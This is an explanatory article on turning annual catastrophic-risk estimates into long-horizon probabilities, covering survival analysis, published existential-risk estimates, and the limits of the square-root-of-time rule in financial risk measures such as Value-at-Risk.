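# Projecting annual catastrophic-risk estimates over long horizons

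## What an annual risk estimate says, and the constant-rate calculation

Researchers often state catastrophic risk as a probability per year. The term covers events such as human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of control over advanced AI. People who use these estimates usually care about a decade, a century or more. The standard conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. A risk of 1 percent a year then becomes a little under 10 percent over a decade and about 63 percent over a century. The formula comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long people, machines or species last. Its main weakness is the assumption of constant risk, since real risks change with technology and politics. Nobody knows the yearly figure well to begin with, either.

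Annual risk estimates are based on either frequencies or degrees of belief. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including estimates of both kinds. For a frequency estimate, researchers count past events, estimate the typical interval between them and calculate a yearly chance, as several have done for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. A degree of belief is one that a person holds for stated reasons and revises as evidence comes in. Most estimates in the field are degrees of belief, since human extinction has no past cases to count. The same arithmetic applies to both kinds, but it cannot correct a bad estimate. The paper cites two estimates of the pandemic risk from laboratory research on influenza that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude,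 although both used the same simple model.

### Four ways to state one risk

Suppose the risk of an event is 1 percent a year. The annual probability, p, is the chance that the event happens within a given year, here 0.01. The survival probability, S(T), is the chance that the event has not happened by the end of year T, so S(1) is 0.99. "Survival" is the conventional term, even for events that most people would live through.

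The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. It differs a little from p because p covers a whole year and h describes a moment. A steady hazard rate leaves a survival probability of exp(-h) after one year, so

p = 1 - exp(-h), and h = -ln(1 - p).

An annual probability of 1 percent corresponds to a hazard rate of 1.005 percent a year, and an annual probability of 5 percent corresponds to 5.13 percent. The two numbers are nearly equal for small risks but diverge for large ones. An annual probability of 50 percent corresponds to a hazard rate of 69 percent a year.

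Adding up the hazard rate over the horizon gives the cumulative hazard, H. A century at 1.005 percent a year gives H = 1.005. Because H can exceed 1, it is not a probability. The probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(-H(t)), which reliability engineers use for component lifetimes, as in IEEE's *Hazard Function*. This formula holds for any known hazard path, including one that rises and falls.

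Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* gives a simple model of where such a hazard might come from. Disasters of varying size strike at some average rate, and a fixed fraction of them are large enough to kill everyone. The hazard rate for extinction is the rate of disasters times that fraction, regardless of the sizes of the smaller disasters. If a disaster strikes every five years on average and one in twenty kills everyone, the hazard rate is 1 percent a year.

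### The chance of a catastrophe and the total of the losses

Those lesser disasters matter a lot to anyone who has to pay for them. Estimating whether a disaster will happen at all by 2100 requires different arithmetic from estimating how much we might lose by then. People easily confuse the two because both start from the same yearly figure.

*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) compares two hazards that have the same expected toll, 50 deaths a year or 500 over a decade, but very different spreads of possible outcomes. Hazard A kills 50 people a year, scattered across a country. Hazard B has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some point in the next decade. If the deaths from A are independent of one another, the ten-year total will nearly always be within fifty or so of 500 (the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about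 22). The total from B will be 0 or 5,000, with a standard deviation of 1,500. Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, used the example to explain why the public tolerates A and objects to B.

Multiplying the annual probability p by the number of years T gives the expected number of catastrophes, which differs from the probability of at least one. For a catastrophe that can recur, at 1 percent a year for 100 independent years, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The chance of none is 37 percent, of exactly one 37 percent, and of two or more 26 percent, so the chance of at least one is 63 percent, not 100 percent. Extinction can happen only once, so only the chance of a first event is meaningful. For recurring losses, one needs the distribution of the total loss, whose standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of years if the years are independent and alike. This square-root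 rule does not apply to the probability. Multiplying 1 percent by the square root of 100 gives 10 percent, which is neither the chance of a catastrophe in the century nor the expected number of catastrophes.

### Deriving the formula

To get through three years without the event, the world has to get through the first, then the second having got through the first, then the third having got through both. Write p₁ for the chance of the event in year 1, p₂ for the chance in year 2 given that year 1 passed without it, and so on. Then

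S(T) = (1 - p₁) × (1 - p₂) × … × (1 - p_T).

This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact whether or not the years are independent, because each factor already takes into account that the world has survived so far. The constant-rate model adds a single assumption, that every one of these yearly figures equals the same known p. The product collapses to (1 - p)^T, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

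P = 1 - (1 - p)^T.

In continuous time, a constant hazard rate h gives H = hT, so P = 1 - exp(-hT). This matches the annual formula exactly when h = -ln(1 - p). Using 0.01 for both p and h, without converting, gives 63.4 percent and 63.2 percent over a century, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of catastrophic risk.

The table gives the constant-rate result for three annual probabilities, with the plain product p × T in brackets.

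| Annual probability | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.996% (1%) | 9.5% (10%) | 63.2% (100%) |
| 1% | 9.6% (10%) | 63.4% (100%) | 99.996% (1,000%) |
| 5% | 40.1% (50%) | 99.4% (500%) | practically 100% (5,000%) |

In the last cell the chance of survival is about 5 in 10²³.

Multiplying the annual probability p by the number of years T is close enough when the product is small. The relative error is roughly half of p × T. The result is about 5 percent too high at a product of 0.1 (10 percent where the formula gives 9.5), about 10 percent too high at 0.2, and more than 50 percent too high at 1. The inputs are so rough that the formula is unnecessary when the product is below 0.1. Multiplying always overestimates the risk if the annual probability is constant, because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice. If the annual probability rises over time,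 multiplying today's p by T can give a result that is well below the actual risk.

At a constant annual risk of 1 percent, the average wait for the event is 100 years and the median is 69. After 200 years without the event, the average remaining wait is still 100 years. Each year's risk is the same whatever happened in earlier years, so a long quiet period doesn't make the event less likely or "due".

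### From a century figure back to a year

Many published estimates start from the long horizon, and the same formula runs backwards:

p = 1 - (1 - P)^(1/T).

At a constant rate, a 50 percent risk over a century is equivalent to 0.69 percent a year, whereas dividing by 100 would give 0.5 percent. A risk of one in six over a century is equivalent to 0.18 percent a year, compared with 0.17 percent by division. The same calculation works for shorter periods, so 1 percent a year is equivalent to 0.084 percent a month.

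The reverse step can change how an estimate looks, and Thorstad (2023) bases an argument on this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Thorstad distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance over the whole span, and relates them with the constant-rate formula. He criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point has enormous expected value if humanity could last another billion years. Thorstad takes the cut to apply to cumulative risk. Humanity must then have at least a one in 100 million chance of surviving ten million centuries, which requires a risk per century of no more than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6, a small error.) Other researchers put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, so the cut, though it looks tiny, requires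 risk per century to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on every century having the same risk. On the "Time of Perils" view, risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. If so, most of the cumulative risk falls in the present century, and a modest near-term reduction could greatly increase the cumulative chance of survival. Thorstad acknowledges this view but mostly sets it aside.

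### Converted estimates in the public database

According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the researcher Michael Aird created a public spreadsheet of such estimates shortly after the review by Beard and colleagues appeared. Aird took many of the estimates from the review's appendix, which he found after he had begun. He announced the spreadsheet in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He worried that people were basing career decisions on one informal survey from 2008, and hoped that a wider range of estimates would reduce the survey's influence.

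A copy of the spreadsheet (Aird 2020), last updated on 20 May 2020, converts estimates of total risk to common yearly and century scales. These include the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of existential catastrophe, the median answer in the 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 odds on the survival of present civilisation. The spreadsheet also includes extinction estimates from the philosopher John Leslie (1996) and from Willard Wells, author of *Apocalypse When?* (2009). The figure of 0.2 percent a year comes from Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016).

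| Estimate | As stated | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 17% over 100 years | 0.19% | 17.00% |
| 2008 survey | 19% over 92 years | 0.23% | 20.47% |
| Rees | 50% over 97 years | 0.71% | 51.06% |
| Leslie | at least 30% over 500 years | 0.07% | 6.89% |
| Wells | 0.3–0.4% a year | 0.35% | 29.57% |
| Simpson | 0.2% a year | 0.20% | 18.14% |

All of these conversions follow the constant-rate formula, and their arithmetic is correct. The results may still not mean what they seem to mean, and Simpson's row is a good place to check.

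Simpson uses the doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in the order of all human births as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If r is the number of people born so far, about 100 billion, the model gives a chance of r/(r + B) that at least B more births will follow. At 140 million births a year, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 700 years. With r fixed at 100 billion, the annual risk falls from 0.14 percent to 0.07 percent over those 700 years. Simpson offers 0.2 percent a year as an approximation for the present century only. Extending that rate further gives a median survival time of about 350 years, half the 700 years in Simpson's model.

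The two decimals in 18.14 percent are spurious, even for a single century. After allowing for uncertainty about r, Simpson puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 13 percent, or 0.17 percent a year over 84 years. Any rate from 0.15 to 0.25 percent rounds to 0.2, and those limits correspond to 14 and 22 percent a century. The estimate's premise, the doomsday argument, is even less secure. Beard and colleagues give it their lowest mark for rigour, and they cite versions ranging from under 2.5 percent over 5,100 years to 20 percent over the next century, a difference of at least 450 times in the annual rate.

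The events in the table also differ. Rees gave odds on present civilisation surviving, Ord's figure includes disasters that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, and Leslie's concerns extinction. Simpson cites Rees's number as a 50 percent chance of human extinction, a much stronger claim than the database records. Aird warned about this on the cover sheet, last updated in May 2023, and added that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. Agreement between rows is therefore weak evidence. A single row is weak evidence too. For extinction by 2100, for example, the spreadsheet records a median of 1 percent and a mean of 8 percent from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. It uses the median, which converts to 1.25 percent a century, whereas the mean would have given 9.9 percent.

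The result also depends on whether the annual rates are averaged before or after conversion. The copy converts eight estimates, the six above plus two of 1 percent over 80 years. Their average is 0.22 percent a year, which the constant-rate formula converts to 19.9 percent a century, while the average of the eight century figures is 18.2 percent. Averaging first gives a higher figure because each further increase in the annual rate adds less to the century risk. If the eight rows represent one person's uncertainty about a fixed rate, 18.2 percent is the right figure for that person's century risk.

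Aird deliberately omits from the database the Stern Review's figure of a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year, because nobody had meant it as an estimate. The review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, had only assumed the figure as part of a model for weighing the interests of future generations. Sandman traces how a Global Priorities Project report said that the review "suggested" the figure, how the report's pull-quote called it an "estimate", and how *The Atlantic* built an article on it. The project published a correction and the magazine changed its text. In May 2016 Fortune (2016) also attributed the figure to the review, and correctly converted it to 9.5 percent for the next century. The same constant rate leaves humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years.

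### Where the error enters

Multiplying each year's survival probability, given survival so far, always gives the correct probability of surviving the whole period. The result is wrong if the calculation holds the annual risk constant when it actually changes. Three hypothetical worlds that all start with a 1 percent annual risk show how much this can matter.

In the first world, the annual rate is known to be a constant 1 percent, and the century risk is 63 percent. In the second, the true rate is unknown and equally likely to be 2 percent or zero. The first year's risk is again 1 percent, but each year without a catastrophe makes the zero rate more credible, so the annual risk falls to about 0.5 percent after 50 years and 0.2 percent after 99. Applying the chain rule to those falling figures gives a century risk of 43 percent. In the third, the annual risk is known, starts at 1 percent,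 and grows by 2 percent of its value each year, reaching about 7 percent in the hundredth year. The century risk is 96 percent.

Independence means that what happens in one year doesn't affect the chances in the next. It fails for a forecaster in the second world, because each year's outcome is evidence about the unknown rate. The forecaster can instead use an exchangeable model, in which the order of the years is irrelevant, and average over possible rates (the beta-binomial calculation is the standard version). This gives a lower long-run risk than a constant rate with the same first-year value. Independence can also fail physically. A war or a plague may weaken the world for years, so that a second, smaller shock is enough to cause a catastrophe. Sandberg notes that ecologists generally find runs of bad conditions more dangerous to a population than the same conditions scattered at random,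 because a run can outlast the time the population needs to recover. Representing this requires a model with persistence, where the hazard stays raised after a shock and then decays.

Stationarity means that the chances for a stretch of years are the same whenever the stretch begins. This is a fair approximation for natural hazards, so a long record of survival can put an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. Fossil evidence also supports the approximation. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found roughly constant extinction rates within families of species. A later study of foraminifera, single-celled marine organisms, found that the risk rose with a species' age, from 0.08 per million years at an age of one million to 0.17 at forty million, but a doubling over forty million years is negligible on a human timescale. No comparable record exists for engineered pathogens or advanced AI. For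 these, the forecaster has to estimate how the hazard will change over time, add it up over the period, and ask whether the danger comes with time spent in a situation (state risk) or with each new advance (step risk).

Forecasters also disagree about what to hold constant. Beard and colleagues generally read risk estimates as assuming that people will keep reducing risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates future risk, though economic development may raise the risk by making global systems more fragile. Ord's figure already allows for the extra effort he expects people to make. Spreading each kind of estimate evenly over a century therefore assumes a different human response to risk.

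A regime is a lasting state of the world with its own hazard rate, such as a cold war or a period in which a working treaty keeps some weapon out of use. Within one regime, the constant-rate formula may work well. Survival probability then falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope changes when the regime does. If the date of the change is known, the chain rule gives the total risk directly. For example, 50 years at 1 percent followed by 50 at 0.1 percent give a century risk of 42 percent. Usually the date is unknown, and so is whether the next regime will be safer. The projection then needs a chance of switching in each year as well as a hazard rate for each regime, and the result can be above or below the 63 percent century risk that a constant 1 percent a year gives.

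## Scaling the size of losses: the square-root-of-time rule

Insurers, banks and governments often know how widely recurring losses, such as flood damage or falls in a portfolio's value, vary over a day or a year, but they have to plan for the total over a longer horizon. The usual shortcut is the square-root-of-time rule, which multiplies a one-period standard deviation or loss quantile by the square root of the number of periods. Most research on the rule comes from finance, where analysts can test it on thousands of daily observations.

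### Where the square root comes from

Suppose the losses in T periods are independent and have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so for the total loss L

Var(L) = σ² + σ² + … + σ² = Tσ², and SD(L) = σ√T.

Under the square-root-of-time rule, the standard deviation of a decade's losses is 3.16 times that of one year's, and a century's is 10 times. The standard deviation grows more slowly than the number of years because bad years and good years partly cancel. The rule holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The variance of the total grows in proportion to the horizon, as *A Clarifying Note on Long-Horizon Investment and Dollar-Cost Averaging* (2026) points out. Some investors nevertheless conclude that risk falls with time, because the average yearly result becomes steadier.

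The rule applies only to deviations from the mean. Sandman's Hazard A kills about 50 people a year, independently of one another. The standard deviation for one year is about 7, so a one-in-a-hundred bad year has about 66 deaths. Multiplying 66 by √10 gives about 210 deaths for a bad decade, less than half the 500 expected in an average decade. The correct figure is the ten-year mean of 500 plus 2.33 times the ten-year standard deviation of 22.4, or about 552.

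Analysts in finance usually set the mean to zero, because the average gain in a day is tiny next to the daily fluctuations. Pitera, Schmidt and Stettner (2023), in *A novel scaling approach for unbiased adjustment of risk estimators*, give the formula for normally distributed results when the mean is too large to ignore. If g is the average gain per period and VaR is the loss quantile,

VaR(T) = √T × (VaR(1) + g) - T × g.

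A steady gain lowers the long-run figure. For hazards such as floods and epidemics, g is negative, and the last term comes to dominate as the horizon grows.

### From the standard deviation to Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank or investor has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a given horizon. If losses are normal with mean zero, the 99 percent VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. A sum of independent normal losses is also normal, so the multiple stays at 2.33 for every horizon T and VaR grows in exact proportion to √T. Sums of losses with other distributions change shape as T grows, so the multiple changes too. In *On time-scaling of risk and the square–root–of–time rule*, Daníelsson and Zigrand (2005) conclude that the rule is right for all quantiles and all horizons only if returns are independent, identically distributed and normal, with zero mean.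 They add that most, if not all, practical applications violate these conditions.

Bank regulators adopted the rule anyway because data were scarce. Under the 1996 requirements, as summarised by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank with its own risk model had to compute a 99 percent VaR every day for a ten-day holding period. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average over the past sixty days. Daníelsson and Zigrand reckon that estimating a ten-day VaR directly would need perhaps 300 separate ten-day returns, or 12 years of trading. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, therefore suggested that banks estimate a one-day VaR and multiply it by √10.

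The practice is still common. Pitera and colleagues cite monitoring reports by the European Banking Authority in which about 80 percent of the institutions scaled their ten-day VaR from a shorter period. Newer Basel rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. BIS requires banks to calculate a 97.5 percent expected shortfall over a base horizon of ten days, then scale it up for assets that take longer to sell. Balter and McNeil note that this scaling formula also uses the square root of time. If every position took 40 days to sell, the ten-day figure would double.

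### Correlated losses

A drought or a recession can last several years, so one bad year often follows another. Write ρ(k) for the correlation between losses k periods apart. The variance of the total then includes a term for every pair of periods:

Var(L) = σ² × [T + 2 × Σ (T - k) × ρ(k)], summing over k from 1 to T - 1.

The factor T - k is the number of pairs of years that are k years apart. If the correlation is 0.5 between years one apart, 0.25 between years two apart, and keeps halving with each additional year, then for T = 10 the sum is 8.0 and the variance is 26.0σ². The standard deviation is therefore 5.10σ. The square-root rule gives 3.16σ, which is 38 percent too low.

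Over longer horizons, the standard deviation under this pattern approaches √3, or about 1.73, times the square-root figure, because years that are far apart are nearly independent. Negative correlation, where a bad year tends to come before a good one, makes the standard deviation smaller than the square-root figure. If the correlation is -0.5 between adjacent years, then alternates in sign and halves with each further year, the ten-year standard deviation is only 1.94σ.

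Analysts test for such dependence with the variance ratio, which is the variance of the T-period total divided by T times the one-period variance. Uncorrelated periods give a ratio of 1, and the first example above gives 2.6. *Synchronization Reveals Market Structure That Classical Randomness Tests Cannot Detect* (2026) applies a version of the test to simulated independent series of 120 to 1,000 observations. The test wrongly reported dependence in 4.5 to 6.2 percent of trials, close to the intended 5 percent. A century of yearly disaster losses would provide only 100 observations, fewer than the shortest of those series.

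### An unknown mean

The calculations so far take the mean as known. In practice, a forecaster estimates it from a historical record, and any error in the estimate repeats in every future year. These repeated errors cannot cancel, so their contribution to the spread grows with T rather than √T.

If the record has n independent years, the estimated mean has a standard error of σ/√n. The error in a forecast of the T-year total then has variance

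Tσ² + T²σ²/n, and standard deviation σ√T × √(1 + T/n).

With a 25-year record, the square-root figure is too low by a factor of 1.18 for the next decade and by 2.24 for the next century. The uncertain mean and the yearly fluctuations contribute equally to the spread when the horizon is as long as the record. This calculation assumes the mean stays the same, and the spread is wider if it drifts.

| Standard deviation of the total, in units of σ | 10 years | 100 years |
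|---|---|---|
| Independent years, known mean | 3.16 | 10.0 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years | 5.10 | 17.2 |
| Correlation of -0.5 between neighbouring years | 1.94 | 5.8 |
| Independent years, mean estimated from 25 years | 3.74 | 22.4 |

Over ten years the correlation of 0.5 matters more than the unknown mean, but over a century the unknown mean matters more.

Simulations of trading strategies show the same effect. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, considers a strategy whose expected yearly gain, estimated from three years of data, equals one standard deviation of its yearly results. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.71 standard deviations. Accounting for this uncertainty raises the one-in-ten worst loss below the starting value over the next three years to 1.48 times what it would be if the expected gain were known exactly. Skewed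 returns, fat tails and bursts of volatility each had a smaller effect.

### Volatility that changes

Markets, like many other sources of loss, alternate between calm and turbulent periods. A common model of this pattern is GARCH, in which each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and the size of the previous day's shock. After a large shock, variance falls gradually towards its long-run average.

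Diebold, Hickman, Inoue and Schuermann examined what this does to the rule in *Converting 1-day volatility to h-day volatility* (1997). Scaled volatilities are right on average in these models, but scaling magnifies the fluctuations around that average, which in fact shrink as the horizon lengthens. The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose the gap between today's variance and its long-run average shrinks by 5 percent a day, as it does in Landolfi's model of a market-neutral strategy. Measured in long-run daily standard deviations, the figures for a 90-day horizon are:

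| Volatility today | Correct 90-day figure | Today's figure × √90 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the long-run level | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| At the long-run level | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Twice the long-run level | 12.2 | 19.0 |

The rule therefore overestimates risk in a crisis and underestimates it in calm periods, when people are most likely to take on new risk. According to *Annual VaR from High Frequency Data* (Pollastri and Schotman, 2016), Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998) likewise found that the rule works reasonably well only when volatility is at its median level.

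Pollastri and Schotman defend the rule for horizons of up to a year. They fitted three models of changing volatility to five-minute prices from 1995 to 2015 for the stocks in the Dow Jones index and for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and concluded that scaling a one-day VaR works well as an approximation. The approximation is fairly loose, since their simulated variances for the fund imply a one-year standard deviation 19 to 24 percent above the scaled one-day figure. Their simulations also leave out jumps and start from the median volatility, which is lower than the average.

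Some of these problems shrink over longer horizons. According to *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026), the fat tails of daily returns largely disappear over several weeks to a few months, and bursts of volatility matter less at monthly and yearly horizons. Long-lasting shifts between calm and turbulent regimes remain a problem.

### Jumps

The rule can fail for VaR when losses are rare and large, even if they are independent and identically distributed across periods. Sandman's Hazard B has a one-in-ten chance of killing 5,000 people in the next decade, or about 1 percent a year. Its one-year 95 percent VaR is zero deaths, because the annual chance of disaster is below 5 percent. Multiplying by √10 therefore gives a ten-year VaR of zero. The actual ten-year VaR is 5,000 deaths, because the chance of disaster over the decade is above 5 percent.

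In Daníelsson and Zigrand's financial version, ordinary returns follow a normal distribution with the historical volatility of the S&P 500, 15.84 percent a year, and crashes arrive at random at a constant average rate. Returns are still independent and identically distributed, so their standard deviation grows exactly with the square root of time, but their quantiles do not. The table gives the 99 percent VaR of a $1,000 portfolio with no average gain, when a crash comes every 25 years on average.

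| Holding period | Correct VaR | One-day VaR × √days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $75.7 | $73.9 | 1.02 |
| 30 days | $140.5 | $128.0 | 1.10 |
| 50 days | $203.4 | $165.2 | 1.23 |
| 60 days | $257.6 | $181.0 | 1.42 |

The paper attributes these results to a crash that destroys 25 percent of the portfolio, but they match its formula for a total loss. For a 25 percent crash, the same model gives a 60-day VaR of about $220 and a ratio of 1.22.

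The ratio rises because the chance of a crash takes up more of the 1 percent that VaR allows for as the horizon lengthens. Over ten days that chance is 0.16 percent, which leaves more than 0.8 percent for bad runs of ordinary returns. Over 60 days it is 0.96 percent, which leaves less than 0.05 percent, so the VaR has to be high enough that ordinary losses almost never exceed it. From 63 trading days, about a quarter of a year, the chance of a crash is above 1 percent and the VaR is the whole portfolio. In the 2003 working version, *On time-scaling of risk and the square–root–of–time rule*, Daníelsson and Zigrand called it misguided to extend the rule to quarterly and longer horizons.

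The error depends on how often crashes occur and how much they destroy. With a total loss every 50 years on average, the 20-day ratio is 1.03, and with one every 10 years it is 1.23. If crashes destroy only part of the portfolio, the cumulative loss over a very long horizon approaches a normal distribution, and the underestimate eventually shrinks.

An average gain also offsets some of the error. With the S&P 500's historical growth of 5.48 percent a year, the two biases roughly cancel at around ten days if crashes are rare. Daníelsson and Zigrand call this a happy coincidence, since regulators use a ten-day horizon. Hazards with no average gain have no similar offset.

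Jumps can make the scaled figure too high as well as too low. Oeuvray and Junod (2018), in *On Time Scaling of Semivariance in a Jump-Diffusion Process*, studied semivariance, a measure of spread that counts only results below a target. They fitted jump models to an index of risky American corporate bonds and found that square-root scaling understated the risk in some periods and overstated it in others.

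### Fat tails

A distribution has fat tails if extreme losses are much more common than under a normal distribution. In many such distributions, the chance of a loss larger than x falls roughly as 1/x^α, and a smaller α means fatter tails. When losses are independent, an extreme total usually comes from a single very large loss, and the extreme quantiles of the total over a horizon T grow roughly as T^(1/α). This matches the square-root rule only if α = 2.

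With α = 3, ten periods multiply an extreme quantile by 2.15, so the square-root rule's factor of 3.16 is too high. With α = 1.5, the correct factor is 4.64, so the rule's factor is too low. The error changes direction at α = 2; the variance is finite above that value and infinite below it. If α were below 1, the total loss in a bad century would be more than a hundred times the loss in a bad year.

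Vlasiuk (2025), in *Lévy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals*, analyzes the case where α is between 1 and 2. In that case, the square-root-of-time rule understates VaR at any horizon longer than the starting one, by an amount proportional to T^(1/α) - T^(1/2). Vlasiuk assumes that this holds only up to a cutoff horizon, beyond which VaR again grows with the square root of time. The paper derives formulas but does not test them on data, so it does not show how often real losses follow this pattern.

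Spadafora, Dubrovich and Terraneo (2014), in *Value-at-Risk time scaling for long-term risk estimation*, measured the effect for distributions with finite variance. They wanted to estimate one-year VaR at 99.93 percent, a level that banks use for their own capital planning. They fitted a distribution to daily profits and losses, then used convolution to compute the distribution of the sum of 250 independent days. When the probability of a large loss fell exponentially with its size, the yearly total was close to normal even at the 99.93 percent level. With the fatter tails of a Student's t-distribution, it was close to normal only if the distribution's degrees of freedom, which play the role of α, were above about 3.41.

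They tested this on a portfolio of ten British stocks with options, using 10,000 random sets of weights. The fitted degrees of freedom averaged 3.13, and about 70 percent of the portfolios fell below the threshold. In the worst cases the one-year VaR was about four times the figure from a normal distribution.

That comparison starts from the daily standard deviation. Multiplying the 99.93 percent one-day loss by √250 instead gives a result that is too high, because that loss already reflects the fat tail, which partly averages out over a year. The square-root-of-time rule can therefore overstate or understate the annual loss, depending on the daily figure used.

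It is also hard to tell which kind of tail a record has. With 500 daily observations of IBM's stock, Spadafora and colleagues could not choose between the two fat-tailed distributions, but with 8,000, Student's t-distribution was clearly better. Records of yearly catastrophe losses are far shorter than either sample.

### Replacing the square root with another exponent

Some analysts multiply the one-period figure by T^H, where H, the Hurst exponent, is estimated from data. The usual rule sets H = 0.5. Movements tend to continue if H is higher and to reverse if it is lower. The variance ratio is then T^(2H-1).

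With H above 0.5, correlations fade so slowly that the gap keeps widening, whereas with correlations that halve each year, growth soon returns to √T. Landolfi calculates that over 750 trading days the square-root figure is too low by a factor of 1.94 if H is 0.6, 3.76 if it is 0.7 and 7.29 if it is 0.8. If H is 0.4, the right figure is 0.52 times the square-root one.

Landolfi also simulated the largest fall from a previous peak. With H at 0.8, the one-in-ten worst fall was eight times as deep as with independent returns. Nearly all of that came from the wider spread at the end of the period. When Landolfi adjusted the returns so that the three-year spread was the same for every H, the worst fall with H at 0.8 was 0.31 times as deep, because persistent returns reverse less often.

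Brandi and Di Matteo (2021), in *On the statistics of scaling exponents and the Multiscaling Value at Risk*, scaled the one-day 95 percent VaR of 27 Dow Jones stocks to a 250-day year and compared it with the VaR of the stocks' annual returns. The estimated exponent H gave a smaller error than 0.5 for most of the stocks. Small differences in H matter at this horizon. Walmart's exponent of 0.43 multiplies the daily VaR by 10.8, and Merck's 0.52 multiplies it by 18.0, compared with 15.8 under the square-root rule.

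The estimates are fragile, however. When Brandi and Di Matteo added one artificial spike to the price history of the telephone company Verizon, its exponent rose from 0.47 to 0.53, which would raise the one-year VaR by 38 percent. The simulations in *Synchronization Reveals Market Structure That Classical Randomness Tests Cannot Detect* recovered known exponents with a bias of less than 0.06, but a bias of 0.06 would change a 100-period projection by 32 percent. A forecaster with a few decades of disaster losses is very unlikely to estimate H accurately enough to project losses over a century.

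### What analysts use instead

The most direct alternative is to estimate risk from past losses over the full horizon. This captures correlations and changes in volatility without a formula, but it requires many separate periods of that length. For a 100-year horizon, two centuries of records provide only two. Overlapping periods add some information, but much less than the same number of separate periods would.

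Forecasters with a model of the short-period process can run it forward one step at a time or fit a separate model for the target horizon. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses both methods. It runs five standard models forward step by step, which earlier research found is usually more accurate unless the model is badly wrong. It fits a separate equation at each horizon for three others, because running them forward would also require forecasting their extra inputs, such as past jumps.

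Convolution works if periods are independent and their distribution is known. Simulation can also handle dependence. In *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk*, Gerlach, Naimoli and Storti (2025) divide past returns by an estimate of each day's risk, then draw repeatedly from the results to build a distribution of ten-day losses. Their method assumes the relationship between VaR and expected shortfall stays the same over time. Brandi and Di Matteo simulated 100,000 years of daily returns for each stock, using a model whose exponent varies with the size of the movement, and obtained one-year figures close to those from annual data.

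Pitera and colleagues still use a single scaling factor, but they choose the smallest one at which the bank's position and capital reserve together have acceptable risk, after accounting for error in estimating the reserve.

For yearly catastrophe losses, simulation is usually the most practical method. The forecaster draws a value for the uncertain mean, then draws each year's loss given that mean and the previous years, and adds up the years. After many repetitions, the 99th percentile of the totals is the 99 percent VaR. The result still depends on the assumed tail and correlations, but the forecaster can vary them to see how much it changes.

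### Why the rule does not work for probabilities

For a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe, the square-root rule gives 10 percent over a century, far below the 63 percent implied by a constant annual rate. The rule relies on good and bad deviations partly canceling in a total, but a quiet year does not cancel a catastrophe in another year.

The rule could be right at every horizon only if the annual risk fell steeply. The two-year risk would be 1.41 percent, which leaves about 0.4 percent for the second year, and by the hundredth year the annual risk would be below 0.06 percent. An estimate of "1 percent a year" does not imply such a decline.

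The square-root rule does not apply to probabilities, even when it applies to loss sizes. If yearly losses are independent and normal with mean zero, a loss threshold with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in one year has a 41 percent chance of being exceeded by the total over a century. Multiplying the 1 percent by the square root of 100 would give only 10 percent. For a catastrophe that can recur and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the standard deviation of the number of catastrophes does grow with the square root of time, from about 0.1 for one year to about 1 for a century.

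Using the square-root rule to convert a century's risk into an annual risk is just as serious a mistake. Dividing a 63 percent century risk by √100 gives 6.3 percent a year, more than six times the correct rate. Compounded over the same century, that rate would make the catastrophe 99.8 percent likely.

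## Projecting when the annual rate itself is uncertain

A forecaster's 1 percent estimate of the chance of nuclear war next year is a credence, an average over possible worlds with different levels of risk. The forecaster cannot yet tell which of these worlds is the actual one, but each year without nuclear war shifts some weight towards the safer ones. After fifty such years, the forecaster would therefore lower the estimate. By contrast, a gambler who knows that a coin has a 1 percent chance of landing tails would not change the odds on the next throw, even after a million heads in a row.

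In a variant of the earlier case of zero or 2 percent, the fixed annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent. The chance of a century without a catastrophe is 90 percent at the lower rate and 15 percent at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, such a century raises the credence in the lower rate from 50 to 86 percent, which puts the risk for the following year at 0.35 percent. Before the century begins, its total risk is the average of 9.5 and 85.3 percent, or 47 percent. The constant-rate formula, applied to the average annual rate of 1 percent, gives 63 percent.

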